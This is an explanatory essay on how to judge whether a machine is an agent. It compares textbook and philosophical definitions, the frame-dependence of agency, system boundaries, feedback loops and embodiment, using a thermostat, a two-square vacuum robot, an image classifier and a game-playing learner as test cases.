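# Agency in artificial systems: how to judge whether a machine is an agent

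## What textbooks and philosophers mean by an agent

In the standard textbooks of artificial intelligence (AI), an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. A household thermostat qualifies because it measures a room's temperature and turns a heater on or off in response. *Artificial Intelligence*, the textbook by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, lists thermostats as agents alongside worms, dogs, airplanes, humans, companies and countries. *Intelligent agents*, a set of lecture slides by Roli drawn from the other standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, groups them with humans and robots. Most people would probably not call a thermostat an agent. They might say that it doesn't do anything, since it is a switch operated by the temperature.

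People who know exactly how a thermostat works can still disagree about whether it is an agent. Either the textbook use of the word is too loose to match the ordinary meaning, or ordinary judgement relies on a further requirement that the thermostat fails. If there is such a requirement, it should be possible to state it and apply it to other machines. Computer scientists and philosophers have tried to define "agent" for different purposes, and much confusion comes from quoting a definition that serves one purpose as if it also served the other.

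### The basic vocabulary

Many AI courses still use the definition that opens Russell and Norvig's (1995) chapter *Intelligent Agents*. An agent is "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and as acting on that environment through effectors, which later editions call actuators. The environment is everything outside the system that the system can sense or affect. A percept is what the sensors deliver at one moment, and an action is what the system then does through its actuators. For the thermostat, the percept is a temperature reading and the only actions are switching the heater on and off. A person has eyes and ears for sensors and hands, legs and a voice for actuators. A program can also be an agent, since it receives keystrokes, file contents and network packets and acts by writing to a screen, a file or the network. Russell and Norvig describe an agent's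 behaviour as a mapping, which later editions call the agent function, from everything it has perceived so far to what it does next.

They use the term "performance measure" for the standard for judging how well an agent does. An outside observer decides what counts as success and scores the agent against it, because, they point out, some agents could not answer if asked for their own opinion and others would delude themselves.

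A bad standard is easy to choose. *Intelligent Agents*, the same chapter in a later edition, uses a robot vacuum cleaner as its running example. If the robot is scored by how much dirt it picks up in an eight-hour shift, its best strategy is to clean the floor, dump the dirt back out and clean it up again. A better measure gives one point for each clean square at each moment. Both measures concern what happens to the floor, and the machine need not contain anything that corresponds to them. Russell and Norvig say explicitly that the goals in their descriptions of agents are simply the standard by which someone will judge the design. In this vocabulary, a thermostat succeeds if the room stays near the temperature somebody chose, which does not imply that the thermostat wants anything.

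### Four definitions

Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 1.1*, define an agent as "something that acts in an environment". This definition doesn't require sensing. Their textbook's introduction mentions wind and rain eroding a landscape as agents, though arguably not computational ones. If the weather acts, it is hard to think of anything that doesn't. The broad definition works for Poole and Mackworth because they set stricter conditions for acting *intelligently*. An agent does so when its actions suit its circumstances and goals, and when it copes with changes in either, learns from experience, and chooses well within the limits of its perception and computing power. A thermostat is an agent under their definition, but it does badly on most of these conditions.

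Russell and Norvig's broad definition adds sensing, which probably excludes the rain but not much else. Their book also contains a much more demanding description, which people quote less often. *What Is AI?*, the opening part of a recent edition, says that an agent is just something that acts, and that all computer programs do something, but that people expect more of computer agents. These should operate autonomously, perceive their environment, keep going over a long period, adapt to change, and "create and pursue goals". The thermostat senses and runs by itself for years, but it creates no goals, and its rule stays the same whatever happens to it. It therefore meets the broad definition but seems to fail the longer description. The two passages are compatible because the definition fixes how the book will use the word, while the description records what people expect of a computer agent.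 Anyone who cites "the textbook definition" should say which passage they mean.

The last item on the list, the ability to create goals, has also changed. In the second edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence*, it was the ability to take on another's goals. A system that takes on others' goals is a deputy, like an estate agent, while one that creates goals is closer to a principal. The ordinary word "agent" covers both, and a machine could easily be able to take on others' goals without being able to create any.

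The third definition came out of work on software. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, surveyed the theory and practice of building such systems, and they distinguished a weak notion of agency from a stronger one. Under the weak notion a system needs four properties:

- autonomy, meaning that it operates without direct intervention by people or other systems and has some control over its own actions and internal state
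- social ability, meaning that it interacts with other agents through some kind of communication language
- reactivity, meaning that it perceives its environment and responds to changes in good time
- pro-activeness, meaning that it takes the initiative and does more than respond.

The new elements are interaction with other agents and initiative. Interaction seems to matter mainly to people who build many programs that have to cooperate, and it would be strange to deny that a solitary animal acts. Initiative matters more, because it bears directly on the complaint that the temperature controls the thermostat.

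*A Stronger Notion of Agency* (1994), Wooldridge and Jennings's statement of the other notion, keeps all four properties and adds that the system's builders must either conceptualise or implement it using concepts usually reserved for people, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. These two options are very different. Implementing beliefs means giving the machine some structure that stores information about the world and guides what the machine does. A programmer who only conceptualises the machine in terms of belief has chosen a way of talking that could be applied to nearly anything, so the choice gives us information about the programmer rather than the machine.

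In *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser look for a definition of an agent that ordinary programs would not meet. They object that Russell and Norvig's broad definition makes every program an agent if the environment is whatever provides input and receives output, receiving input is sensing, and producing output is acting. The word would then not distinguish agents from other programs. They propose instead that an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it "over time, in pursuit of its own agenda", and does so in a way that affects what it will sense later.

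Franklin and Graesser's test case is a payroll program, which fails for two reasons. Its output does not normally affect what it reads next, and it runs once and then stops until someone calls it again. A spell checker that a writer starts by hand fails for the same reasons, but one that monitors typing and corrects errors as they occur might pass. A thermostat and a bacterium both pass. Franklin and Graesser are openly uneasy about this ("Strange things sometimes happen at the extremes"), but they accept the result.

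The phrase "its own agenda" sets a weaker requirement in this definition than it first appears to. Franklin and Graesser allow that someone else may have designed the agenda into the system. They even consider an agent whose only drive is to do whatever George tells it, and they conclude that it acts autonomously, though only barely, because its own drive leads it to consult George and obey him. On this reading, an agenda is a system's own if it is what makes the system act. People who object to calling a thermostat an agent will want "own" to mean more than that.

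The definitions differ on whether the thermostat and the payroll program are agents. Franklin and Graesser give the verdicts in the last row themselves, and most of the other verdicts follow from the wording of each definition.

| Definition | Thermostat | Payroll program |
|---|---|---|
| Poole and Mackworth | Agent | Agent, presumably |
| Russell and Norvig, broad definition | Agent | Agent, if reading input counts as sensing |
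| *What Is AI?*, longer list | Falls short: creates no goals, does not adapt | Falls short: does not keep going, creates no goals |
| Wooldridge and Jennings, weak notion | Not an agent: no communication with others | Franklin and Graesser leave the question open |
| *A Stronger Notion of Agency* | Not an agent | Not an agent without the weak properties and mental concepts |
| Franklin and Graesser | Agent | Not an agent |

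In the last row, the thermostat is an agent and the payroll program is not, even though the payroll program is more sophisticated: it calculates tax for thousands of people, while the thermostat compares two numbers. Franklin and Graesser judge a system by how it connects to the world, and the thermostat's action warms the air that it will measure a minute later. This is at least a definite proposal about where the line falls, and it depends on the system and its surroundings rather than on what people call them.

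### A tool for analysis and design

Russell and Norvig never claimed to have found such a line. They call the notion of an agent "a tool for analyzing systems, not an absolute characterization". One could view a pocket calculator as an agent that perceives the keystrokes "2 + 2 =" and chooses the action of displaying "4", but this adds hardly anything to our understanding of calculators. The 1995 chapter describes a clock as a degenerate agent that has no percepts and whose action is to move its hands. When its owner flies from California to Australia, the clock shows the wrong time, but it still counts as rational because it acts as well as its equipment allows.

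The notion of an agent is clearly useful as a design tool. Writing down the performance measure, environment, actuators and sensors before writing a program forces a designer to make decisions that are easy to put off. For a system that analyses satellite images, the later edition of *Intelligent Agents* gives correct categorisation as the measure, a link from the satellite as the environment, a display as the actuator, and arrays of coloured pixels as the sensor input. A designer can benefit from this exercise without believing that the system *is* an agent, but sometimes it is not worth the trouble. Another *Intelligent Agents*, a set of course slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, follows the same textbook, yet its list of tasks that need no full agent model includes finding faces in a picture and learning which thermostat settings a household prefers at each hour of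 the week. The textbook and the slides differ at most over when this form of description is useful, not over any fact about image software.

A harder case in the same chapter is whether an automated taxi should treat another vehicle on the road as an agent or as an object that obeys the laws of physics, like waves on a beach. The answer depends on whether the vehicle's behaviour is best described as maximising a performance measure whose value depends on what the taxi does. Poole and Mackworth take a similar view. In *Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of their third edition, they call agents with preferences or goals purposive and all others "nature", and they treat this classification as a modelling assumption. A drug-sniffing dog can be a purposive agent in one application and part of nature in another. On this view, the thermostat has preferences embedded in it, such as keeping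 the room pleasant, though it arguably does not know that it has them.

When a textbook calls a machine an agent, it therefore shows only that someone can describe the machine in a certain way, which is no evidence about what the machine is. Someone who doubts that thermostats are agents can accept that they can be described this way and still doubt that they are agents.

Sceptics should still ask why the agent description helps a great deal with some systems and hardly at all with calculators. The cause presumably lies in the systems themselves. If so, whatever makes the description work may be the further requirement that ordinary judgement seems to rely on. The tests below therefore look for properties of the machine, not for whether the word "agent" is useful.

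### Two senses of "autonomous"

Nearly every definition of an agent includes the word "autonomous", which has two meanings that people regularly confuse. One is operational autonomy, which means running without step-by-step direction from a person. Poole and Mackworth use this sense when they call an agent autonomous if it acts with no person intervening, and semi-autonomous if a person stays involved, perhaps by supplying its perceptions and carrying out the task.

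Russell and Norvig, by contrast, call a system autonomous to the extent that its own experience, rather than its designer's built-in knowledge, determines its behaviour. This second property is autonomy from design. In a footnote to the 1995 chapter, they say this sense is stronger than "not under the immediate control of a human", as in "autonomous land vehicle".

Russell and Norvig give the example of a clock whose manufacturer somehow knew that the owner would fly to Australia on a certain date, and built in a mechanism to move the hands by the right number of hours that day. The clock would show the correct time in Sydney without help, so its operational autonomy would be complete, but they say the intelligence seems to belong to the designer. They find the same weakness in the dung beetle, which plugs the entrance of its nest with a ball of dung. If someone takes the ball away while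 the beetle is carrying it, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest. Evolution has built in the assumption that the ball will be there, and the beetle cannot tell when that assumption is wrong.

A thermostat, like the clock, needs no supervision, and its rule comes entirely from the factory. By contrast, a system that advises doctors on diagnoses might improve with every case it sees but depend on a nurse to type in each symptom and a doctor to carry out each recommendation. It would have little operational autonomy but a good deal of autonomy from design. Both properties come in degrees. Russell and Norvig think it would be unreasonable to require complete independence from the designer at the start, since a system with no built-in knowledge and no experience could only act at random.

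The ambiguity matters in practice because the operational sense is easier to demonstrate. A manufacturer can show a machine running unattended for a month without showing where its behaviour comes from. Evidence that a system learned its behaviour also doesn't establish whether it can safely run unsupervised.

### Why philosophers need a notion of minimal agency

Philosophers have usually started with people when explaining action. *Introduction*, the first chapter of an edition of Russell and Norvig's book, traces the approach to Aristotle, who held that a logical connection between a goal and knowledge of an action's outcome justifies the action. His example is a man who needs a covering, knows that a cloak is a covering, and concludes that he has to make a cloak. Much later philosophy also starts with people and explains an action by what the person wanted, believed or intended. This works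 well for cloak-making and excludes the thermostat, but it appears to exclude too much. A bacterium that swims towards food has, as far as anyone can tell, no beliefs about food and no reasons for swimming. Yet it seems natural to say that the bacterium does something when it swims, and that something happens to it when a current carries it along. A theory that begins with human intentions cannot describe that difference. Minimal agency is the name for whatever separates the simplest things that act from things to which events merely happen. The textbook sense of "agent" is too broad to capture it, since Poole and Mackworth's version covers even the rain, and full human intention is more than a bacterium could have. Whether a thermostat has minimal agency is a better question than whether it is an agent, because people who disagree about minimal agency at least mean the same thing by it.

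### Four machines and an order of questions

Four simple machines are enough to test the possible requirements for agency. The mechanism of each is known, so any dispute about them is about agency and not about how they work.

The first machine is the thermostat. The second is the vacuum cleaner from Russell and Norvig's chapter, which lives in a world of only two squares, A and B. It senses which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. It sucks up the dirt if there is any and otherwise moves to the other square. The third is an image classifier, a program that takes the pixels of a picture and outputs a label such as "cat". Instead of writing its rule by hand, its builders gave it many correctly labeled pictures, adjusted it until its labels matched, and then stopped changing it. The fourth is a program that learns to play a video game from reward. It receives a number after each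 move and changes how it plays to increase its total over time.

Most of these machines have only some of the properties that usually occur together in animals. The thermostat's actions change the room temperature it later senses, but it never learns. The classifier learned its rule from examples, but its label for one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next. The vacuum cleaner moves around and changes its surroundings, but it follows a three-line rule that somebody wrote. Only the game player both learns and is affected by the results of its actions.

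The longer list in *What Is AI?* supplies most of the questions to ask of them, but the system's boundary has to be settled first. With a thermostat, for example, the warmth of the room is an input if "the system" means only the box on the wall, but part of the system if it also includes the heater and the air. Once the boundary is set, we can identify what crosses it inwards as perception and what crosses it outwards as action.

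Persistence comes next, since a system pursues a goal over time, and something must last through that time and carry information from one moment to the next. Goals follow, with the question of whether the thermostat in any sense aims at twenty degrees or the room only ends up at that temperature. Learning comes after goals because it means improvement through experience, and judging improvement requires a standard. For the game player that standard is the total reward, which raises a further question about learning from the consequences of one's own actions.

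None of these tests is yet a requirement for agency. The thermostat fails the learning test, for example, but it remains open whether a thing must be able to learn in order to act, since a bacterium that never learned anything would still swim.

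## Drawing the system's boundary and finding its perception and action

Before anyone can test a machine for perception, memory or goals, they have to decide what counts as part of the machine. This choice matters even for a thermostat. The box on the wall and the whole heated room have different inputs and outputs, so a test for agency might give different results for the two.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that something similar is true of every system. They work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. They define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and claim that we can measure it only relative to a reference frame, a set of choices that the observer has to make because the system doesn't determine them.

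### Four properties and four choices

The argument starts from four properties, which Abel and colleagues adapt from a 2009 account by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde:

- individuality, meaning that a boundary separates the system from its surroundings
- source of action, meaning that what the system does originates in the system
- normativity, meaning that goals or norms regulate how the system deals with its environment
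- adaptivity, meaning that the system adjusts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of those goals.

An observer has to make a choice to check each of the four properties. For individuality, the observer must draw a boundary around the system, and for the source of action, they must pick the variables for a causal model of it. For normativity, they must choose a principle that separates meaningful goals from meaningless ones, since any behaviour fits some goal if the goal can be trivial enough. For adaptivity, they must decide which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. A system has agency only if it has all four properties, so if each property depends on a choice, whether the system is judged to be an agent also depends on those choices.

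The two-square vacuum cleaner can correctly be called either adaptive or fixed. It sucks on a dirty square and moves on from a clean one, so its output changes with its input, but it always does the same thing on the same kind of square. The engineer Lotfi Zadeh wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, and that what matters is what it is adaptive to.

### Where a system ends

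The boundary comes first because it determines what counts as an input or an output. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that traditional models of rational action treat the agent as if it were cleanly separated from its environment. The usual textbook diagram also separates the two, with a box for each and arrows between them.

The physicist Niels Bohr gave an example in which the separation is less clear. If a person uses a stick to feel her way across a dark room, she notices the floor at the stick's tip, and it is natural to count the stick as part of what perceives and acts. If she looks at the stick to see what kind of wood it is, it is one more object in the room. Anna Harutyunyan, who co-wrote *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, discussed the example in her 2020 essay "What is an agent?" and noted that we might plausibly draw the boundary with the stick inside or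 outside. Her field has not answered the question in her title. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), researchers have developed many standard models of the environment but none of the agent. A popular learning algorithm can't serve as that model, since it is only one instance of an agent.

In a better-known example, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook that he always carries. They argue that the notebook does for Otto what biological memory does for other people, and that his mind therefore extends into it. Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026), in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, use the case to argue against any strict split between agent and environment. They also report the standard objection, from Adams and Aizawa, that coupling is not constitution.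 Even if Otto and his notebook work closely together, it doesn't follow that the notebook is part of Otto. This seems right, but it doesn't tell us what would be enough to make something a part.

The choice of boundary between agent and environment has mathematical consequences, as Jiang (2019) shows in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*. A program that learns to play video games often starts by shrinking the high-resolution screen image. We can count the shrinking step as part of the agent, which then receives the full image, or as part of the environment, which then delivers a small one. The program runs the same way in either case. But reinforcement learning theory defines an action's value relative to the situation in which the agent takes it, and the two boundaries give different sets of situations, so the values generally differ.

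Even the best way to behave can change. In a simplified version of one of Jiang's examples, a game ends in room A or room B, each with two levers. Lever A gives one point in room A and nothing in room B, and lever B does the reverse. Earlier moves affect the chance of ending in room A, which ranges from one half to certainty. A processing step erases the room's name before the program chooses a lever.

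If the erasing step belongs to the environment, the agent never finds out which room it is in, so its optimal policy is to steer towards room A during the game and then pull lever A. If the erasing step belongs to the agent, the agent receives the room's name, and its optimal policy is to pull the matching lever. This always earns a point, so the earlier moves don't matter. The actual program could never follow this second policy, because it erases the information it would need. Jiang shows that demonstrations of the policy can be useless to such a learner.

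At the extreme, one can draw the boundary so that the agent sees the computer's random number generator. The game then contains no chance events, and the optimal policy is that of a player who knows every outcome in advance.

### Two boundaries for one thermostat

Suppose we draw the thermostat's boundary around the box on the wall. The input is the air temperature at the sensor, and the output is a signal to the heater. Because the heater warms the air that the sensor measures next, the box meets Franklin and Graesser's condition that an agent must affect what it will sense later.

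Now suppose the boundary runs around the whole room, including the box, the heater and the air. The air temperature is no longer an input, because it is inside the system. Electricity and cold come in from outside, and the walls leak some heat, but too little to change the weather noticeably. This system has no sensor for anything outside itself, and its outputs have no real effect on its later inputs, so it fails the condition that the box met.

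The heater still comes on when the air cools, but the loop that used to cross the boundary now lies entirely within it. Someone with a different theory could even consider the room a better candidate for agency than the box, because the room keeps one of its own internal conditions steady, much as a mammal keeps its body warm. So whether "the thermostat" counts as an agent depends on where we draw the boundary.

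### Arbitrary, or relative in the way velocity is

Velocity also depends on a frame of reference, but that doesn't make it a matter of taste. A passenger walking up the aisle of a train might move at one metre per second relative to the train and thirty-one relative to the track. Both figures are correct, and adding the train's speed to the first gives the second. Observers on the train and beside the track agree about whether the passenger reaches the dining car.

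Agency resembles velocity in some of these ways. Once someone has stated the thermostat's boundary, whether its output affects its later input is a question of fact, which anyone can check by disconnecting the heater. Other facts don't depend on the boundary. Jiang notes that a fixed policy earns the same expected total reward from the start of the game under any boundary, since one could estimate that total by running the program many times and averaging. Many learning algorithms also behave the same under every boundary.

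Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They leave a mathematical definition of a reference frame, and a formal proof that agency depends on one, to later work. Without that definition, there is no rule for calculating how a verdict about agency should change from one frame to another.

The general claim that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame is also stronger than the claims that support it. Those are that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries, that in some cases two choices of variables give different answers about whether an agent is present, and that many systems are adaptive in one frame but not in another. All of these could be true even if every sensible frame gave the same verdict on some systems. Perhaps, on every sensible frame, a bird is an agent and a rock is not. Those verdicts would still be relative to a frame, but the choice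 of sensible frame would make no practical difference.

The comparison with velocity also works less well for some of the four choices than for others. Moving the boundary changes which thing we are judging, so unsurprisingly the verdict can change. Abel and colleagues anticipate this complaint and reply that their argument doesn't rest on the boundary alone. But a standard for what counts as adaptation looks more like a definition than a frame. Two people can agree about the height of a hill and disagree about whether it is a mountain because they differ over how high a mountain has to be, not because they measure from different frames. Much of the disagreement about whether a fixed rule is "adaptive" also seems to be about definitions.

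It is fair to call judgements of agency relative, but Abel and colleagues also call the choices behind them arbitrary, which is a stronger claim. Several choices can be plausible without being equally good. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to select a frame. One possible principle they mention, based on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is to select the frame that best predicts or explains what the system does.

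In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) express a principle of this kind mathematically. They count a group as a single agent when treating it as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts its behaviour. In one simulation, 1,000 citizens of five countries voted on how much their countries would pollute. The researchers then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new result by modelling each country as one agent. When each country adopted the median vote, this method reduced the prediction error by 88.6 percent compared with assuming that nothing had changed. When each country let a randomly selected citizen decide, the method increased the error by 9.3 percent. The simulation is only a proof of concept, with very simple citizens and preferences, but it shows how a boundary around a country could be a good choice under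 one voting system and a bad one under another, regardless of the observer's taste.

The same paper has an example closer to the game player. Some programs that learn from reward have two parts, an actor that picks moves and a critic that predicts how much reward each move will bring. The actor tries to get high predictions from the critic, and the critic tries to predict accurately. Neither aims at the reward itself. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a one-move version of the problem, we can correctly describe the two parts together as a single agent that maximises reward. The boundary therefore affects which goal we find, as well as whether we find an agent. They also prove that some groupings can't produce an agent, except in the trivial sense in which everything is an agent. Roughly, a grouping can't produce one when each part would follow the same rule however the rules around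 it changed, and the description of the whole keeps different inputs distinct.

Other recent work tries to take the choice away from the observer. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) treats finding the boundary as an optimisation problem, in which the best description of an agent is the one that scores highest on certain measures of intelligence and consciousness. This settles the boundary only for people who accept those measures. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects to modelling agents from the outside because the result may vary with the level of agency the observer assumes. In *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, Tsiokos (2026) makes the time horizon and the list of relevant outputs part of the system's description, so he considers the dependence on these choices "not an arbitrary observer effect". The paper is a single-author preprint that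 relies heavily on his own earlier theory. None of this work proves the general claim about frames, and nobody seems to have published a direct rebuttal of it.

A tester can handle this problem by stating the boundary and keeping to it. In the tests that follow, the thermostat is the box on the wall, and the heater and the air are outside it. The vacuum cleaner is the robot, and the floor is outside it. The image classifier is the finished program, without the people and procedures that trained it. The game player includes the part that changes how it plays, but not the game or the score.

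### The rule that links percepts to actions

Once we have a boundary, we can list what crosses it in each direction and ask how the outputs depend on the inputs. Roli's slides, *Intelligent Agents*, write the textbook answer as

f : P* → A

Here P is the set of possible percepts, P* is the set of all finite sequences of percepts, and A is the set of actions. The agent function f assigns an action to every possible percept history, including those that will never occur.

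The agent program is the code that runs on a machine and produces this behaviour. Russell and Norvig's 1995 chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, illustrates the difference between the program and the behaviour with a calculator's square-root key. An enormous table listing the root of every number would describe the key's behaviour, but the calculator contains no such table. It can start with a guess and improve it until its square is close enough to the number entered. The table and the short program implement the same function, and a person who could only press keys and read the display could not tell them apart.

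The function takes the entire history of percepts as its input, but the program gets only the latest percept. If earlier percepts matter, the program has to store them.

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* adds the machine to this description. A program l running on a machine M implements an agent function, written Agent(l, M), and the program's value in an environment is the value of that function there. The same program can implement different agent functions on different machines. For example, a chess program that moves in time on a fast computer may still be calculating when its clock runs out on a slow one.

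The textbook definition leaves open whether agency belongs to the function or to the program. Russell and Norvig discuss an agent that looks up every action in a prepared table, and give several reasons not to build one. For chess, the table would need about 35¹⁰⁰ entries. The designer would take far too long to fill it in, the system would be lost if the environment changed unexpectedly, and even a system that could learn would take forever to learn all the right entries. These are serious problems for an engineer, but they don't show that the table would ever act wrongly, and Russell and Norvig say that it does what they want. Anyone who thinks a lookup table isn't an agent, but a program with the same agent function is, must be relying on what happens inside the system.

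### A world of two squares

The vacuum world is small enough to write out. The robot senses which of the two squares it is on and whether that square is dirty, which makes four possible percepts. Its available actions are to move left, move right, suck, or do nothing. Its rule needs one line for each percept:

| Percept | Action |
|---|---|
| On A, clean | Move right |
| On A, dirty | Suck |
| On B, clean | Move left |
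| On B, dirty | Suck |

The program in Roli's slides is even shorter, because it checks for dirt first and so deals with both dirty squares in one line.

The agent function is much larger than the rule. After one step there are 4 possible percept sequences, after two steps there are 16, and after t steps there are 4ᵗ. A table that covers every sequence up to ten steps long therefore has

4 + 4² + 4³ + … + 4¹⁰ = 1,398,100

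rows. Four lines can replace all of them because the action in each row depends only on the last percept in the sequence. This is a very special kind of function. With four percepts and four actions there are only 4⁴ = 256 rules of this kind, whereas a designer filling in the full table could choose any of the four actions separately in each of the 1,398,100 rows.

The robot's own behaviour rules out most of those rows. One row in Roli's slides gives the right action after the robot has found square A clean twice in succession. But a robot that follows the rule moves right as soon as it sees that A is clean, so its next percept will come from B. If its movements always succeed and dirt can reappear at any moment, the first percept can be any of the four, but after that the robot's own action determines which square it will be on, leaving only the dirt uncertain. That leaves 4 × 2ᵗ⁻¹ possible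 sequences of length t, or 4,092 sequences in total up to ten steps, which is less than 1 percent of the table.

### Checking for a closed loop

An image classifier also has an agent function, which assigns a label to each picture. It runs in an open loop because its labels don't affect which pictures it receives later, whereas the vacuum cleaner runs in a closed loop because its outputs affect its later inputs.

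*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) gives a minimal description of an agent as a system that is influenced by past observations and acts to influence future ones. The paper uses "plasticity" for a system's capacity to be influenced by what it observes, and "empowerment" for its capacity to influence what it later observes. The classifier has some plasticity but no empowerment when its owner uses it normally.

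Empowerment has a precise definition. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) traces it to work by Klyubin and colleagues in 2005, and to a later version by Capdepuy that measures the flow of information from a system's actions to its subsequent observations. For a single action A and a single later observation O, it comes to

empowerment = max I(A; O)

where I is the number of bits of information that the observation carries about the action, and the maximum is over all the ways of choosing actions. Suppose that the thermostat can turn the heater on or off, and that ten minutes later the reading is always higher if the heater was on and lower if it was off. The later reading then reveals which of two actions occurred, so the thermostat's empowerment is one bit. If somebody leaves a window open on a windy day, the reading becomes a less reliable guide and the figure falls. If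 somebody disconnects the heater, it falls to zero. The classifier scores zero too, because the next picture carries no information about the last label.

The same program can pass or fail this test depending on how people install it. If an engineer mounts the classifier's camera on a motor that turns towards whatever the classifier labels "cat", its labels will affect which pictures it receives next. Even without the motor, a person might look at the label and point the camera somewhere else, in which case the label affects later pictures through that person. A tester therefore has to examine the installed system, not just the program.

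But a closed loop isn't enough for agency, because it looks much the same from the other side. The room takes in heat from the heater, and its temperature affects what the thermostat does next. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* proves that an agent's plasticity is identical to its environment's empowerment, and vice versa. So these two measures can show that the thermostat and the room influence each other, but not which of them is the agent. To decide that, we need a reason to call one side's inputs perception and its outputs action.

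### When an input is a percept and an output is an action

Textbooks rarely give such a reason. In a set of lecture slides, Baltieri jokes that in reinforcement learning "we (don't) explain agency by (not) defining other concepts". If every input to a system counted as perception and every output as action, a stone would count as perceiving sunshine and acting by giving off heat at night.

A more useful rule is that an input is a percept only if the system uses it to select among outputs. The thermostat receives a temperature reading and electrical power. It uses the reading to select between on and off, while the power keeps it running. The thermostat also slightly warms the wall behind it, but this waste heat does not count as an action because it is not one of the options the thermostat selects between. The stone has neither percepts nor actions under this rule because it has no separate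 mechanism for selection, and its temperature follows the heat that flows in and out. The rule leaves some borderline cases, such as the metal strip that many old thermostats use to sense temperature, which bends as it warms. The strip becomes a sensor when someone connects it to a switch so that its bending determines whether the heater runs.

The same thing may also count as an observation at one time and an action at another. Gupta, in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the distinction can shift as an agent gains control over its environment and understands it better. A beginner at a ball game mostly watches where the ball goes, but an expert controls the ball well enough that we could reasonably describe its position as something she does.

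Selection requires alternatives, so a system with only one possible output can't act in this sense. Tsiokos checks his measure against this case and confirms that a system with a single action has zero bits of empowerment over any period. In a second check, he models a system whose behaviour follows a schedule set from outside. The system appears to have one bit of empowerment if the observer wrongly treats the schedule as the system's own choice, but it has none if the observer correctly treats the schedule as part of the surroundings. A heater on a timer, for example, changes the temperature by going on at seven and off at nine, but it doesn't select between on and off.

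The source-of-action condition is supposed to deal with this problem. Abel and colleagues contrast a bird that flaps its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks down. The flapping originates in the bird. We could describe falling over as the wall's action, but the energy for it came from the ball and the crane operator, so it seems better to say that the wall isn't the source.

Energy can't be the whole explanation, because no agent supplies all of its own. The thermostat's power comes from the mains, and a bird's comes from its food. Where the behavior is selected seems to matter more. A bird's nervous system has a lot to do with whether it flaps now or in ten seconds, but once the ball has hit the wall, very little inside the wall affects whether it falls.

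By this standard the thermostat is a marginal case. It resembles the wall in one respect, because once its owner has set the dial, the temperature determines what it does. Hence the complaint that it is merely a switch operated by the temperature. But cold air turns the heater on only because the thermostat connects the two, and if two of its wires were swapped, cold air would turn the heater off. The thermostat therefore supplies the rule, although the designer put it there and the temperature determines when it applies. Whether we notice this depends on which variables we include in our model, as Kenton and colleagues concede about their own causal test for agents. A model that includes only the temperature and the heater shows one causing the other. If we add a variable for the thermostat's rule, the model contains something that could be an agent.

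The thermostat is the source of its action only in the thin sense that the mechanism that selects the action is inside its boundary. This distinguishes it from the heater on a timer if we draw the heater's boundary to exclude the timer. If we include the timer, the schedule becomes the system's own mechanism, but the system still doesn't use percepts to select its outputs.

### Does an agent need a body?

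Some philosophers would rule out software as an agent from the start because they think only something with a body can perceive and act. In *An Eye for an 'I'*, a master's thesis in logic, Miller (2025) argues that agency requires a sense of embodiment, since an agent has to perceive its surroundings and be able to change them. People learn what their actions do by handling objects, moving around and adjusting their senses, which helps them better predict what will happen next time.

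A program can sense and manipulate a world made of software. In their 1995 chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig expected readers to doubt that a keyboard and a screen could be a real environment. They answer that what matters is how complex the relationship is between the agent's behaviour, the percepts it receives and the goals it is supposed to achieve, not whether the environment is real or artificial. A robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt has a physical body, but the lighting never changes, the parts are all of one kind, and it can only accept or reject them. A program that flies a simulated Boeing 747 has no body, yet it has to choose from a wide range of actions, in real time, in a detailed environment that responds to each of them, so it would be odd if the robot could be an agent and the program could not.

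The simulator is a physical computer, and the pilot program physically changes it. Defenders of embodiment who insist that the world must be physical would therefore have to explain why changes to a computer's memory don't count as manipulating the world when changes to the position of a machine part do. Miller is less strict. She accepts that some AI models are low-level agents, and that something can be an agent over a limited world, such as that of a simple game, but she claims that its level of agency will be limited in the same way.

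This weaker claim is more plausible, and she has some evidence for it. In the game Breakout, the player slides a paddle from side to side to bounce a ball at targets. A program that had learned the game struggled when researchers moved the paddle higher up the screen, while people adapted quickly. Miller suggests that the task had barely changed for the people, because they were still making the same movements with their hands and eyes. For the program, it was more like having to control one's own hand from a metre away. A body may well be useful because it gives a learner familiar controls to carry from one task to the next. That would explain why the program coped badly with the new game, but it is no reason to deny that the program was perceiving and acting when it played the old one.

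## Persistence: state, memory and continued operation

In their longer description of a computer agent, in their *Introduction*, Russell and Norvig expect it to "persist over a prolonged time period". This could mean that the process keeps running, that the system carries information forward and uses it later, or that the system keeps an aim and returns to it after an interruption or a setback. Animals usually persist in all three ways at once, which makes it easy to treat evidence of one as evidence of the others, but simple machines often persist in only one.

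An image classifier connected to a security camera can run continuously for years without keeping any state, which is information that depends on what has happened to the system so far. It labels each picture from that picture alone, so yesterday's pictures do not affect today's labels, and it has no unfinished task to resume after a restart. The numbers that its builders adjusted also last for years, but they make up its fixed rule, and the camera's pictures do not change them.

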